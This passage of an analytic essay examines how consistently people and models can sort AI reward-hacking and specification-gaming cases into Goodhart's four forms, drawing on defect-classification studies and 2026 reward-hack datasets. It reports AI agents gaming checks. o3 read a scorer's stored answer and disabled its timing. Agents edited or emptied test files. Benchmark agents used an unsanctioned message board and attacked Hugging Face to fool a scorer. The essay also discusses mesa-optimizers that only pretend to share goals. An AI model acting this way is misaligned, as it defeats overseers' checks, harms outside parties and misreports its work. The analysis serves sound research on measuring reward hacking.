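| Source | Coders | Items | Categories | Agreement |
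|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Two inspectors, one the code's author | 99 defects | 11 types | κ = 0.66 |
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Two inspectors, one the code's author | 41 defects | 11 types | κ = 0.82 |
| Falessi and Cantone | 112 trained students | 24 planted defects | 6 types | 57% between two students |
| Matalonga and colleagues | An expert and three trained developers | Not stated | The company's own | κ = 0.53 |
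| Matalonga and colleagues | The same four and a new hire | Not stated | The company's own | κ = 0.44 |
| The Shape of Code | Two people | 215 Linux changes | 4 purposes | κ = 0.805 |
| The Shape of Code | Five people | 962 defects | 13 impacts | κ = 0.26 to 0.29 |
| The Shape of Code | Five people | 675 defects | 13 impacts | κ = 0.28 to 0.33 |

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one reason for the spread. The number of categories can't explain all of it, because inspectors choosing from 11 types did far better than readers choosing from 13 impacts. The coders' knowledge of the case seems a better explanation. The inspectors had the code in front of them and one of them had written it, whereas the five readers had only a few paragraphs written by somebody else.

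This is a problem for the four forms, because applying their tests requires facts that short reports tend to omit. A coder who was present when a laboratory chose its reward could say what range the designers had checked and who changed what, but someone who reads about the case two years later probably could not.

Consistency also depends on how the categories are defined. Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005), in *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification*, designed a defect classification scheme for the part of Bosch that makes electronic controls for petrol engines. They had seen companies invent schemes with categories so vague that a developer could say "to me everything is a logic defect". They advise defining each category with the people who will use it, illustrating it with an example from the company's own work, and having between five and nine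 categories, about as many as a person can hold in short-term memory. They report good reliability for the resulting scheme.

Goodhart's law has fewer categories than that, only four, and they come with good examples. But the familiar examples involve basketball, windmills and cobras, and someone classifying failures at an AI laboratory would need examples from reward models and training runs.

### Agreement with a machine

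Matalonga and colleagues also trained a program to assign the company's categories, using 236 defect reports that the company had already classified. On reports held back from training, the best method, decision trees, reached a κ of 0.92, while a simpler method based on word frequencies reached between 0.31 and 0.47. They suggest that with results like the decision trees', a company could skip training its staff to classify defects.

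The program's 0.92 and the staff's 0.53 measure different things. The staff judged defects independently of one another. The program predicted existing labels, so it would get a perfect score for reproducing the habits of whoever had entered them, including their mistakes. Matalonga and colleagues say that for a busy software company they prefer consistent classification to correct classification.

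I doubt that a catalogue of proxy failures should make the same choice. Any fixed rule produces perfect consistency, even one that assigns a form by the first letter of the report's title. A laboratory that used a model to label its cases would need to check the model's labels against cases whose cause it knew independently.

### One flaw from several viewpoints

Training and fuller reports won't make people agree on a label if two incompatible labels are both correct. Bishop and Bailey wanted a taxonomy of security flaws to give each flaw exactly one place, as biological classification gives each species one genus, one phylum and one kingdom. They insisted on this because counts of flaws by class mean little if the same flaw could have gone in another class.

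They tested three schemes with two well-known flaws, and both flaws fit several classes under every scheme. One was the xterm flaw, with its three descriptions from three points of view. The other was in fingerd, a Unix service that answered requests for information about a computer's users. It copied each request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length. An attacker could send a request that was too long, overwrite the memory beyond that space, and make the computer run instructions hidden in the request.

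A programmer who maintains fingerd would say that the length check is missing. Someone responsible for the operating system might say that the system should never have let a program run a visitor's data as instructions. At a lower level, a third person could blame the copying function, which is given no limit on how much it may write. A developer could repair any of the three, and each repair alone would at least make the attack harder.

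The lecturer of a 2026 course at UC Davis still uses xterm and fingerd to compare classification schemes, thirty years after Bishop and Bailey did.

With the four forms, the viewpoint problem is mainly about who counts as the regulator, as with the teacher who alters grades. A coding manual could settle this with a rule that coders always take the viewpoint of whoever chose the proxy for the task. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but coders could follow it.

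### A different level or a different cause

Analysts using a catalogue like CWE can also disagree about how specific an entry to choose. For the website whose calculator runs whatever visitors type, one analyst might record Code Injection and another Eval Injection, which is a variant of it. They agree about the mistake but describe it at different levels of detail. A third analyst, who thinks the real mistake was to let strangers use the calculator at all, would choose an entry about access control.

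An ordinary κ counts two different entries as a disagreement, even when they belong to the same class. Calculating agreement twice, once on the exact entries and once after replacing each entry with the class above it, would be more informative. Suppose two analysts classify 100 flaws and choose the same entry for 55, different entries within the same class for 25, and entries in different classes for 20. Their raw agreement is 55% on entries and 80% on classes. The analysts need a rule about how specific to be for the 25 cases and a rule about which mistake to treat as the cause for the 20.

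MITRE advises analysts to prefer base and variant entries, which addresses disagreements about the level of abstraction. It also distinguishes primary from resultant weaknesses and tells analysts to look for the mistake that came first, which resolves some disagreements about the cause. This works for an overflow that starts with an arithmetic error. It helps less with fingerd, where the operating system's permissiveness and the missing check were both there before the attack.

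The evidence that this guidance works is indirect. Alec Summers of MITRE has said that people now choose those entries more often. If so, they seem to be following the advice on level of abstraction. But two people can both pick precise entries and still disagree on which one, and a longer list of precise entries gives them more ways to disagree. The agreement figures above don't show how consistently people choose among CWE's 956 weaknesses, because they come from schemes with 4 to 13 categories or from one company's own list.

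The four forms include subforms, so two coders can agree on the form but disagree on the subform. For example, if one coder writes "metric manipulation" and the other writes "intermediary intervention", they agree that the failure is causal. A study that has coders assign subforms should therefore report agreement at both levels.

### How much disagreement is tolerable

How consistent the labels need to be depends on what people do with them. Suppose a laboratory starts limiting how hard it selects, and this cuts the true share of extremal cases among its failures from 40% to 20%. Suppose also that each coder mislabels a fifth of the extremal cases as non-extremal and a fifth of the other cases as extremal. The recorded share would then fall from 44% to 32%, a drop of about a quarter, although the true share had halved. Two coders with these error rates, whose errors were independent, would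 have a κ of about 0.35 on the cases from before the change.

If they were wrong in only a tenth of cases, their κ would be about 0.63 and the recorded share would fall from 42% to 26%. This drop still understates the improvement, but it is accurate enough for deciding whether to keep the limit. El Emam and Wieczorek also warn that common statistical tests can be quite misleading when one variable is an unreliable label.

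An engineer working on a single case cannot rely on an average. If the failure is labelled "regressional" but is really extremal, and she therefore keeps choosing the highest score, she will make things worse. She would need either better agreement between labellers than this or a second opinion.

Companies use defect classifications even when agreement is less than excellent. The firm that Matalonga and colleagues studied used its classified defects to plan staff training, although agreement among people who knew the categories had a κ of 0.53. Together with the results from the two pairs of inspectors, this suggests that classification schemes are usable with a κ of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 when the coders are trained and know the software. A κ of at least 0.6 would be a reasonable requirement for the four forms under similar conditions. Outsiders with only short incident reports might do no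 better than readers of defect reports, who reached about 0.3, a level El Emam's guidelines would rate as inadequate.

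## Attempts to assign specification-gaming cases to one form

Nobody seems to have published figures on how far people agree when they sort cases into the four forms, as has been done for software defects. The few attempts to assign cases to a form, mostly by one or two people, reach different answers, and one writer gave several different answers himself.

### One example under every label

This blogger applied the forms to agreement between people, which is easy to take as a sign of good reasoning. Powerful people get more agreement than their arguments deserve, so he tried to assign power to one of the forms. He chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal. At one point his list had come close to classifying power as extremal, because it gave power as a regressional example and being the dictator of a small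 country as the extremal version.

All four labels can be right because "power" doesn't specify what happened, which a coder has to know before choosing one. Suppose a manager judges her plans by how many colleagues agree with them. If her staff flatter her to get promoted, the failure is adversarial. If she gets them to agree by reminding them that she signs their contracts, it is causal. If she asks ten people and trusts those who agree most keenly, some of whom are only timid, it is regressional. If she becomes so senior that nobody dares to object, and agreement no longer shows whether a plan is good, it is extremal.

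The blogger also had trouble separating regressional from extremal cases. He thought they were the same type of error at very different sizes, and drew the line at the edge of normal experience. A commenter said instead that a regressional proxy stops working as soon as someone optimizes it, while an extremal one works for a while and then fails. The commenter's regressional example was an empty email inbox, which usually means that someone has dealt with her messages, but not if she has set up a filter to delete them all.

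Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the filter is a causal failure, and a regressional proxy with normal noise doesn't stop working. One case can also involve both forms, although the commenter concluded that they exclude each other because a proxy can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while.

### Krakovna and Kumar's map

The most systematic attempt sorts kinds of problems instead of single cases. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar began with three specifications of a system's objective: what the designer wants (ideal), what she states (design), and what the system's behaviour shows it to be pursuing (revealed). They added two more levels. The model specification is the best objective that she could have stated in her chosen framework, and the implementation specification is the code that actually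 runs. Most of the forms then correspond to gaps between neighbouring levels:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Even the best reward in this framework only approximates what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse reward than the framework allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The running code has flaws that let the system tamper with its reward | Causal |
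| Implementation to revealed | The system behaves badly for other reasons, such as unsafe exploration | None |

The extremal row includes both specification gaming and side effects. In specification gaming, the intended behaviour earns more reward than anything similar to it, but a very different behaviour earns even more. Krakovna and Kumar call this a change in regime. In a side effect, the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, which they call model insufficiency. For example, a robot might earn the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase.

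Their example of tampering comes from Rocks & Diamonds, a small test world where the goal is to deliver diamonds to a certain area. If the agent changes the reward function so that it also rewards rocks, its reward goes up but the number of diamonds delivered doesn't. This fits the causal form as they define it, with the agent intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the regulator to intervene, so the example fits it only if the agent counts as the regulator's tool.

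The border between the first two rows, regressional and extremal, is doubtful. Krakovna and Kumar say the regressional form occurs when the behaviour with the highest reward isn't exactly the best behaviour, but that is also true of every case in the extremal row. The two rows differ in whether the designer could have written a better reward in the same framework. A coder would therefore need to know what other rewards the designer could have written, which a description of the failure seldom includes. Krakovna and Kumar say they are also unsure about this border, because a badly chosen framework could also produce extremal failures.

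They found no single row for the adversarial form, since an adversary can exploit any difference between goal and proxy. They do include it when they consider mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. A mesa-optimizer might have roughly the designer's objective (regressional), have a different objective that happens to serve the designer's as a side effect (extremal), serve the designer's objective as a means to its own (causal), or only pretend to share it (adversarial). Good behaviour alone isn't enough to rule out the last case.

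Krakovna later wrote that she still endorsed the mapping and that the concepts she had trouble matching were usually the ones that confused her most. She had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the two schemes, but few did, and she concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought. The mapping therefore shows that two people could agree on one arrangement after discussing it, but it is little evidence of how they would have matched the schemes separately.

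### Researchers who label their own cases

Researchers who mention the forms in passing often change the definitions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) is about AI systems that promise to follow instructions on how to do a task and then don't. A model might promise to read each file individually, for example, but read them all in one batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the model's text alone which it had done. The paper calls this failure regressional, but its explanation that a correlation "breaks at the optimum" sounds more like the extremal form. Krakovna and Kumar's category of side effects seems closer still, since a reward that depends only on the text is the same however the model reads the files.

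*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies the forms to Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recordings in which AI agents cheat on command-line tasks. The collection has 11 categories of exploit, and the paper gives a form to four of them:

| Exploit | Form given |
|---|---|
| A hollow implementation that passes the checks without doing the work | Extremal |
| Faked output | Extremal |
| Reading the checker's source code to extract the expected answers | Adversarial |
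| Satisfying the letter of a constraint and violating its intent | Causal |

None of the four cases is regressional. The paper defines the adversarial form as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal, which would cover nearly everything in a collection of exploits. The agents were also prompted to look for hacks, so an agent that read the checker's source code was following instructions, and it is hard to say whether it had a different goal. The paper leaves labelling each recording for future work.

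The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also defines the adversarial form by behaviour, as a policy actively manipulating the proxy. According to the paper, its experiments involved no such cases because the models weren't powerful enough. It treats the causal form as a generalization of the regressional one. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by that reward will then produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, because nobody intervened. The paper predicts that the two forms will behave similarly in its data, so measurements like these could not settle the disagreement.

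If a model overwrites its own score, the case is causal under Krakovna and Kumar's classification but adversarial under the definition in *Scaling Laws*. Two coders, one trained on each source, would disagree on every such case, even if they agreed on all the facts.

### A sorting project without any takers

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggested putting each of many examples of Goodhart's law into one of the forms, a simple project that might have exposed these differences early. The examples could come from the public list of specification-gaming cases, Wikipedia's article on perverse incentives, and a paper on mesa-optimization. The exercise would either test the forms or reveal better categories. Manheim's reply under the post addressed the objections but didn't take up the project.

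No published attempt appears to have used two or more coders. Doing so wouldn't take much work, since an archived copy of the public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has only 74 lines. With 70 cases spread evenly over the four forms, a κ of 0.68 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.81. That would be precise enough to distinguish good agreement from the κ of 0.3 for people reading defect reports, but not to show that κ was above 0.6.

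### Eight cases, coded as an illustration

The following codings illustrate how to apply the decision procedure to actual cases. No second coder has checked them, so they aren't evidence that the procedure works. The starting assumption is that each AI system is the regulator's tool, so its actions count as the regulator's own.

**The boat race.** In the game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to finish the race quickly and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. Krakovna and colleagues describe how it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal, with good reason, because following the track earns more than similar ways of driving, but circling earns more than any run that races as intended.

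The strongest alternative is to classify the boat race as causal, because at a lower score that an honest racer could also reach, sampling an honest run would remove the failure. Choosing between extremal and causal requires missing data on how race progress changed with the score during training. The case is extremal if progress rose and then collapsed, and causal if some boats were racing while others circled at the same score. Progress may also never have risen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reserves the term "Goodharting" for cases where optimizing the proxy helps at first and then hurts, so a boat that circled from the start would not count.

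A program playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely just before it would have lost. If the proxy is how long the program avoids losing, this is a case of causal Goodhart. Games that last equally long without a pause require good play, so choosing one of those instead would remove the failure. But a paused game can last forever, and no game played without pausing does, so extremal Goodhart is the best alternative. Whoever classifies the case needs to know how long a game had to last to earn the program's score. If a good player could last that long without pausing, the causal label is correct.

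In a simulated-evolution experiment, researchers bred virtual creatures for speed and got very tall ones that moved fast by falling over. The breeding program only selected among bodies, so the causal form does not apply. The case looks extremal because speed stopped indicating an ability to walk once the bodies were tall enough. The best alternative is the regressional form. Shorter creatures may also have gained some speed by toppling, and if that gain varied among them like ordinary noise, the researchers selected for more of it. To decide between the two forms, a coder would need to know how much of the shorter creatures' speed came from falling.

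A simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. This suggests the extremal form, because those assumptions were good enough for ordinary walking.

Krakovna and Kumar's map puts specification gaming in the extremal row, but it also counts the environment's code as part of the implementation, and flaws in the implementation belong in the causal row. Causal is therefore the best alternative to extremal. Choosing between them requires knowing how robots that covered the same distance without the bug were moving, and that information is missing. If they were walking, causal fits better under the sampling test, and if none could get as far, extremal fits better.

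A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The camera image lies between the goal (a grasp) and the proxy (people's approval), and the hand changed the image without grasping anything. This is an intermediary intervention, so the case belongs to the causal form.

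The main argument for the extremal label is that the reward came from a model trained on people's judgements, and that model could have failed on a position unlike any those people had judged. A coder would want a sample of other pictures that looked just as convincing, and a count of how many showed real grasps. If most did, the causal label is right.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer in memory and returned it. The program also disabled a step the scorer needed to time it accurately, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

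Interfering with the timing clearly manipulates the metric, so the form is causal if o3 counts as a tool. The sampling test doesn't quite confirm this, because no program that left the timing alone would be that fast. But unlike in the boat race, someone classifying the case can see the intervention in the code and doesn't have to infer it from a sample.

The strongest alternative classification is adversarial. METR notes that o3 earned no reward for its score on these tests, and thinks it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward. Settling the classification would require knowing whether training gave o3 a habit of passing checks by any route or a goal that it would also pursue in other ways, which is not known.

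In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

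Fooling a scorer is causal Goodhart if the agents are tools, and adversarial Goodhart if they are agents with their own goals. Some of the agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is odd for a tool that maximizes one score. Knowing how training produced the behaviour would help to decide between the two forms, but METR's investigation did not cover this.

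The sampling test does not help classify the impossible tasks, because nobody can pass one honestly. The case may not count as a proxy divergence, since METR found that the agents never discovered a general way to get past the scorer in the period it studied. A catalogue would need to mark such cases as attempts.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) retells a case OpenAI described. A reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on their outputs, and several models became fixated on the creatures.

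Of the eight cases, this one is the best candidate for the regressional form. The bonus resembles luck from one output to the next, because it depends on whether a goblin appears and not on the quality of the answer. Selecting for reward therefore selects for the bonus as well as whatever quality the reward measures. The case could instead be extremal, because occasional goblins might have made answers livelier and become a problem only when they were everywhere. Knowing whether readers preferred answers with a single goblin would help decide between the two forms.

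Four of the eight cases (the boat, Tetris, the hooked legs and the hand) could be either causal or extremal, depending on how good untampered results with the same score would have been. Failure reports usually omit this information because it concerns runs without tampering.

### Tool or agent

The codings change if the AI system counts as an agent. A moderate rule would be to count it as one when there is evidence that it knew what people wanted and did something else:

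| Case | Form if the AI is a tool | Best rival | Form under the moderate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Extremal | Causal | Extremal |
| Paused Tetris | Causal | Extremal | Causal |
| Falling creatures | Extremal | Regressional | Extremal |
| Hooked legs | Extremal | Causal | Extremal |
| Robot hand | Causal | Extremal | Causal |
| Timed program | Causal | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Hugging Face | Causal | Adversarial | Adversarial |
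| Goblins | Regressional | Extremal | Regressional |

If every system is treated as a tool, four cases are causal, three are extremal and one is regressional. Under the moderate rule, two of the causal cases become adversarial, so extremal is the most common form.

The evidence for those two changes is fairly strong. After o3 produced its plan for the timed program, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. METR contrasts this with the boat-racing agent, which had no general knowledge of what the game represented and so couldn't have known that it was cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

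Instructions made little difference to o3. METR ran it 20 times on another task with each of several prompts. MIRI reports that o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt, and in 19 (95%) when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance, but the request clearly didn't stop the cheating. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one instance of any of them cheating in this way.

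Under the moderate rule, however, two programs that tampered with their scores in the same way could be assigned different forms, depending on what the model said afterwards. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks did match the user's intentions. If a model learned to deny knowing that its hacks went against those intentions, its adversarial cases would also be reclassified as causal.

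A broader rule would count any system optimized for a score as an agent whose goal is the score. All eight cases would then be adversarial, so the label would not help a catalogue tell them apart. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of cobra effects, in which an incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal, allows this rule. The boat had no original goal, so the metric becomes its only goal. Since the metric isn't what the designer wanted, the boat counts as an agent with a different goal, much like the cobra breeders.

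A coder using the behavioural definition in *Scaling Laws* would only need to know whether the system actively manipulated the proxy, not what it intended. This makes the timed program adversarial, and arguably the robot hand too, although researchers trained the hand in 2017, five years before *Scaling Laws* described its own models as too weak for such strategies. The coder must instead decide what counts as "actively", which is difficult for the hand because it interfered with the camera's view but presumably didn't know that anyone was watching.

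*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) avoids the question. It cites the four forms, then treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, the component that scores the work, rather than of the agents. For the timed program, this would direct attention to the scorer, which left the correct answer where o3's program could read it. The scorer needs the same repair whether or not o3 has goals. Recording the party separately from how the proxy failed would also help. In six of the eight cases, all except the goblins and the falling creatures, the coder could record the party as "the optimized system" without deciding whether it wanted anything.

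### What a list of striking failures leaves out

Only one of the eight cases looks regressional, probably because of which cases people collect. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, in which Krakovna announced the public list, says that the term refers to behaviours that are clearly hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". A regressional failure is usually just a suboptimal solution. For example, a laboratory picks the model with the best test score and gets one that is good but slightly worse than the score suggested. Nobody submits such a case to a list of hacks, and the entry rule would exclude it if they did.

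The list also depends on what people think is worth submitting. According to a note under another copy of the announcement, public attention to the list had brought in new submissions. Krakovna has said that tools for explaining AI safety have more impact if they are fun, which is true and a good reason to keep such a list. But people might not have noticed the goblins if the reward model had favoured something less amusing, such as semicolons, so the list is a poor sample of specification-gaming cases.

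The school example illustrates how large the distortion can be. Suppose the head teacher selects 400 pupils who each scored 4, and also writes a 4 on the papers of two randomly chosen pupils. As before, about one of the 400 has learned nothing or less. Each of the two has an even chance of having learned nothing or less, so on average one of them will have. A list that accepts only cases with no learning at all would therefore contain, on average, one regressional case and one causal case. But nearly all the selected pupils have learned less than their scores suggest, so there are actually about 400 regressional failures and 2 causal ones.

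Nobody knows the real ratio, which depends on how noisy the proxies are and how bad a result has to be before someone reports it. Heavy-tailed noise would make dramatic regressional failures more common. But the direction of the bias is clear, and a laboratory that used the public list to set its budget would probably spend too little on better measurement.

METR's search for cheating was biased in a similar way. On one set of tasks, it began by reading the runs with abnormally high scores. In a check on an older model, this method found three of the five known cases of cheating, and a second AI model reading the transcripts found four. METR also read every run in the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating by o3. It found far more examples, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced a high score.

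A laboratory that read every run would still miss most regressional cases, because a run that scored well by luck contains nothing suspicious. It would have to retest the models it selected, including the ones that seemed fine, and record how far their scores fell to find these cases.

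## What agreement has been measured on labels for reward hacking

One coder's labels for eight cases can't show whether people agree. Researchers who build detectors for reward hacking have labelled much larger collections, one with over 170,000 cases, and several of these researchers measured agreement. Their labels record what an AI system did or which part of its surroundings it exploited. None of the five labelling schemes below, all from 2026, uses the four forms of Goodhart's law.

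Agreement on whether a case is a reward hack needs a separate figure from agreement on which kind it is, because two labelers might agree that a case is a hack but disagree about the kind.

### Labels for locations and acts

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, label hacks by location. Their collection, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, and 268 of them contain a hack. The scheme has 54 subcategories in four groups, each defined by its target:

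| Group | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite exploitation | The tests and other evaluation code | Replacing a real check with one that always passes |
| Solution quality degradation | Properties of the solution's code | Writing more lines of comments than of code |
| Context exploitation | Sources of information | Finding the exact problem on the web and copying the answer |
| Execution environment hacks | The system that runs the code | Filling a cache with the expected results in advance |

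An engineer who reads one of these labels knows where to start looking. But knowing the location isn't enough to tell which form of Goodhart's law applies, as with the program that marked essays by their length.

Location can also mean either where the agent made the change or what the change exploits. If an agent's solution just looks up the answers to the visible tests, the offending code is in the solution, but Deshpande and colleagues file it under test suite exploitation because it targets the tests. A coding manual would have to specify which meaning coders should use.

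In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead label what a model did. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, programming problems and collected 173,561 attempts. A second model, GPT-5.4, sorted most of these into eight categories, including test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special-casing of the visible tests and evaluation bypass. There were also categories for honest work, both correct and wrong.

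### Whether a run is a hack

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on agreement about reward hacking labels. It tested seven AI agents on three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one.

In the entity-overlap task, rows are grouped as if by customer, and each customer's rows share an offset that can't be worked out from the other data. An agent can look up the offset in the training data to improve its public score, but this doesn't help on the hidden test, which contains only new customers. In the near-duplicate task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the no-signal task, the answers are coin flips, so no method can be expected to get more than 50% right on fresh data.

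Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each of 1,258 runs had ended in a hack:

| Task | Runs | Share Claude flagged | Share GPT flagged | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 418 | 81% | 84% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-duplicates | 420 | 72% | 73% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| No signal | 420 | 12% | 21% | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All | 1,258 | 55% | 59% | 93.6% | 0.87 |

The judges agreed less on the no-signal task than on the entity-overlap task, and the rarity of hacks doesn't explain the low κ. Chance agreement was 0.72 in the no-signal task and 0.71 in the entity-overlap task, so the two kappas are fairly comparable. Of the 96 no-signal runs that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 41. In the other two tasks, GPT flagged every run that Claude did, plus 19 more.

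Prasad and colleagues attribute the split to the judges' different thresholds for noise. In the smallest no-signal tasks, the public test had only 20 rows. A random guesser has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but an agent that tries 50 unrelated rules and keeps the best has a 65% chance of doing so. A judge has to decide how much of this luck amounts to hacking, because some is usually present. In this task, 69% of the "not a hack" verdicts were on runs that did worse on the hidden test than on the public one, typically by about half a percentage point. The typical gap was 25 points for the "hack" verdicts.

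Choosing the best of 50 noisy scores is a regressional failure. Lists of striking hacks tend to omit such failures, but these judges were told to count ordinary optimization of a bad proxy as hacking, even without a deliberate exploit. The judges agreed least on the task closest to the regressional form, even though they were deciding only whether a failure had occurred. Some disputed runs involved more than luck, since agents often used the public test's answers to choose between models.

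The high figures for the other two tasks probably overstate what coders would achieve with an ordinary incident report. The judges had instructions that named the planted shortcut for each task, and they saw the hidden-test scores. A coder reading about a failure in a real laboratory usually has neither piece of information.

Agreement between two models also doesn't mean that they are right. A person labelled 31 runs, mostly hard ones, without seeing the models' labels. After unclear labels were removed, each model matched the person on 19 of 25 runs. Where the two models agreed, they matched the person on 18 of 23 runs and differed from the person in the same way on the other five. Prasad and colleagues warn that the hand-labelled runs are too unusual to estimate general accuracy. A third model, GLM-5.2, labelled all 1,258 runs and reached a κ of 0.93 with GPT and 0.87 with Claude, but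 it could share their mistakes.

### Attempts that fail

Jiang and colleagues use two labels to account for failed attempts to cheat. The act label is positive if the final files show a shortcut, whether or not it worked. The outcome label also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. If an agent deletes a test that its program fails, but the program still fails another visible test, the act label is positive and the outcome label is negative.

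The number of hacks depends heavily on the label. Among the training runs in which the agent could edit the tests, 11,003 were hacks by the act label and 294 by the outcome label. The two labels can also differ when a shortcut appears to do no harm. In 150 runs where the agent couldn't edit the tests, the program took a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests.

A failed attempt to hack the reward by editing the tests isn't a proxy divergence, but the tests are just as easy to edit whether or not the edit works. A catalogue that left out failed attempts would lose most of the evidence about this weakness.

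Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, also defined hacks by the agent's actions, and registered the definition before the analysis. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests, so a correct solution could fail. In some runs, the models had a tool for reporting a fault (the escalation channel), a written policy against hacking, or both. A run counted as a hack if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct.

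GPT-4o read the final code for signs of reward hacking, and an automatic audit checked whether the test files had changed. A run was labelled a hack if either check flagged it. The two checks can give different results and both be right, because an agent can edit the tests and still leave honest code. A κ between them would therefore mostly measure how often agents cheat in both ways in the same run.

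Using only one kind of act as the definition would have changed the result of the experiment:

| Definition | Hacks with neither measure | Hacks with both measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding only | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| Test editing only | 35 | 15 | 57% |
| Either | 85 | 19 | 78% |

Each count is out of 360 runs. A laboratory that read only the final code would have overestimated how well the measures worked.

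Gomez also needed to know which solutions were correct, and the faulty tests couldn't show that. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 independently wrote a checking program for each problem, using only the problem statement. In 424 disputed runs, the two sets of checks never genuinely conflicted over the rules. Coders can evidently tell whether an AI system met the goal when the goal is a precisely stated programming problem, but few goals outside programming are stated so precisely.

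Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on the act label in 95.9% of 107,035 runs (κ = 0.90). A person outside the research team, who didn't see the existing labels, agreed with them on 97.0% of 305 runs (κ = 0.94). This person made every final decision but had a language model's help in reading the code, which may have raised the agreement.

Five of the person's nine disagreements were about edits to the test file, such as a changed expected output. Nobody disputed that the file had changed, but the person didn't count these edits as shortcuts. Gomez's audit avoids this disagreement by counting every change, though it may also count harmless ones.

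The choice of which runs to examine had a larger effect than the coders' disagreements. At first, Jiang and colleagues sent GPT-5.4 only the runs that had passed the visible tests or changed them, and skipped very short solutions. When they went back to the skipped runs, they found another 8,413 hacks, 4.8% of the collection. In many of these runs, the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution.

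### Which kind of hack

The person who checked the 305 runs agreed much less often with GPT-5.4 on the exact category, at 78.5%. Jiang and colleagues give no κ for this. No whole number of runs out of 305 gives 78.5%, but 124 of the 158 runs that both the person and GPT-5.4 labelled as hacks does, as does 216 of the 275 that GPT-5.4 had judged individually. If the person used each category about as often as GPT-5.4 did, κ would be roughly 0.7 with either denominator. That is well below the 0.94 for whether a run was a hack, and about the same as trained inspectors reached when classifying software defects by type.

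Most of the disagreements were between hard-coding and special-casing, or between evaluation bypass and test tampering. A coder could apply either of the first two labels to the line "if the input is 5, print 120", because it hard-codes an output and treats one input as a special case. The nearest equivalents of these two labels in TRACE are "hardcoded outputs" and "input recognition". Both belong to the broader category of test case targeting, so coders who mixed them up would still agree on the category.

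TRACE reports better agreement on the type of hack than on whether there is one, but its figure for type is too uncertain to outweigh the opposite result from HackTrace. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations, and a table of results gives a κ of 0.776 for whether there is a hack and 0.820 for its type. Elsewhere, Deshpande and colleagues report the 0.82 in connection with the reviewers' acceptance of about 81% of the samples. Cohen's κ also compares two coders who give each case one label, whereas TRACE had three reviewers and about 39% of its cases have several types of hack.

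The cases may also have made the reviewers' job easier. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each hacked conversation from the name and description of one type of hack, with an instruction to represent it faithfully, whereas real agents don't read the definitions first. Reviewers rejected more of the samples in categories that Deshpande and colleagues call subjective, such as runtime manipulation and complexity gaming (deliberately inefficient solutions), and the final collection excludes the rejected samples.

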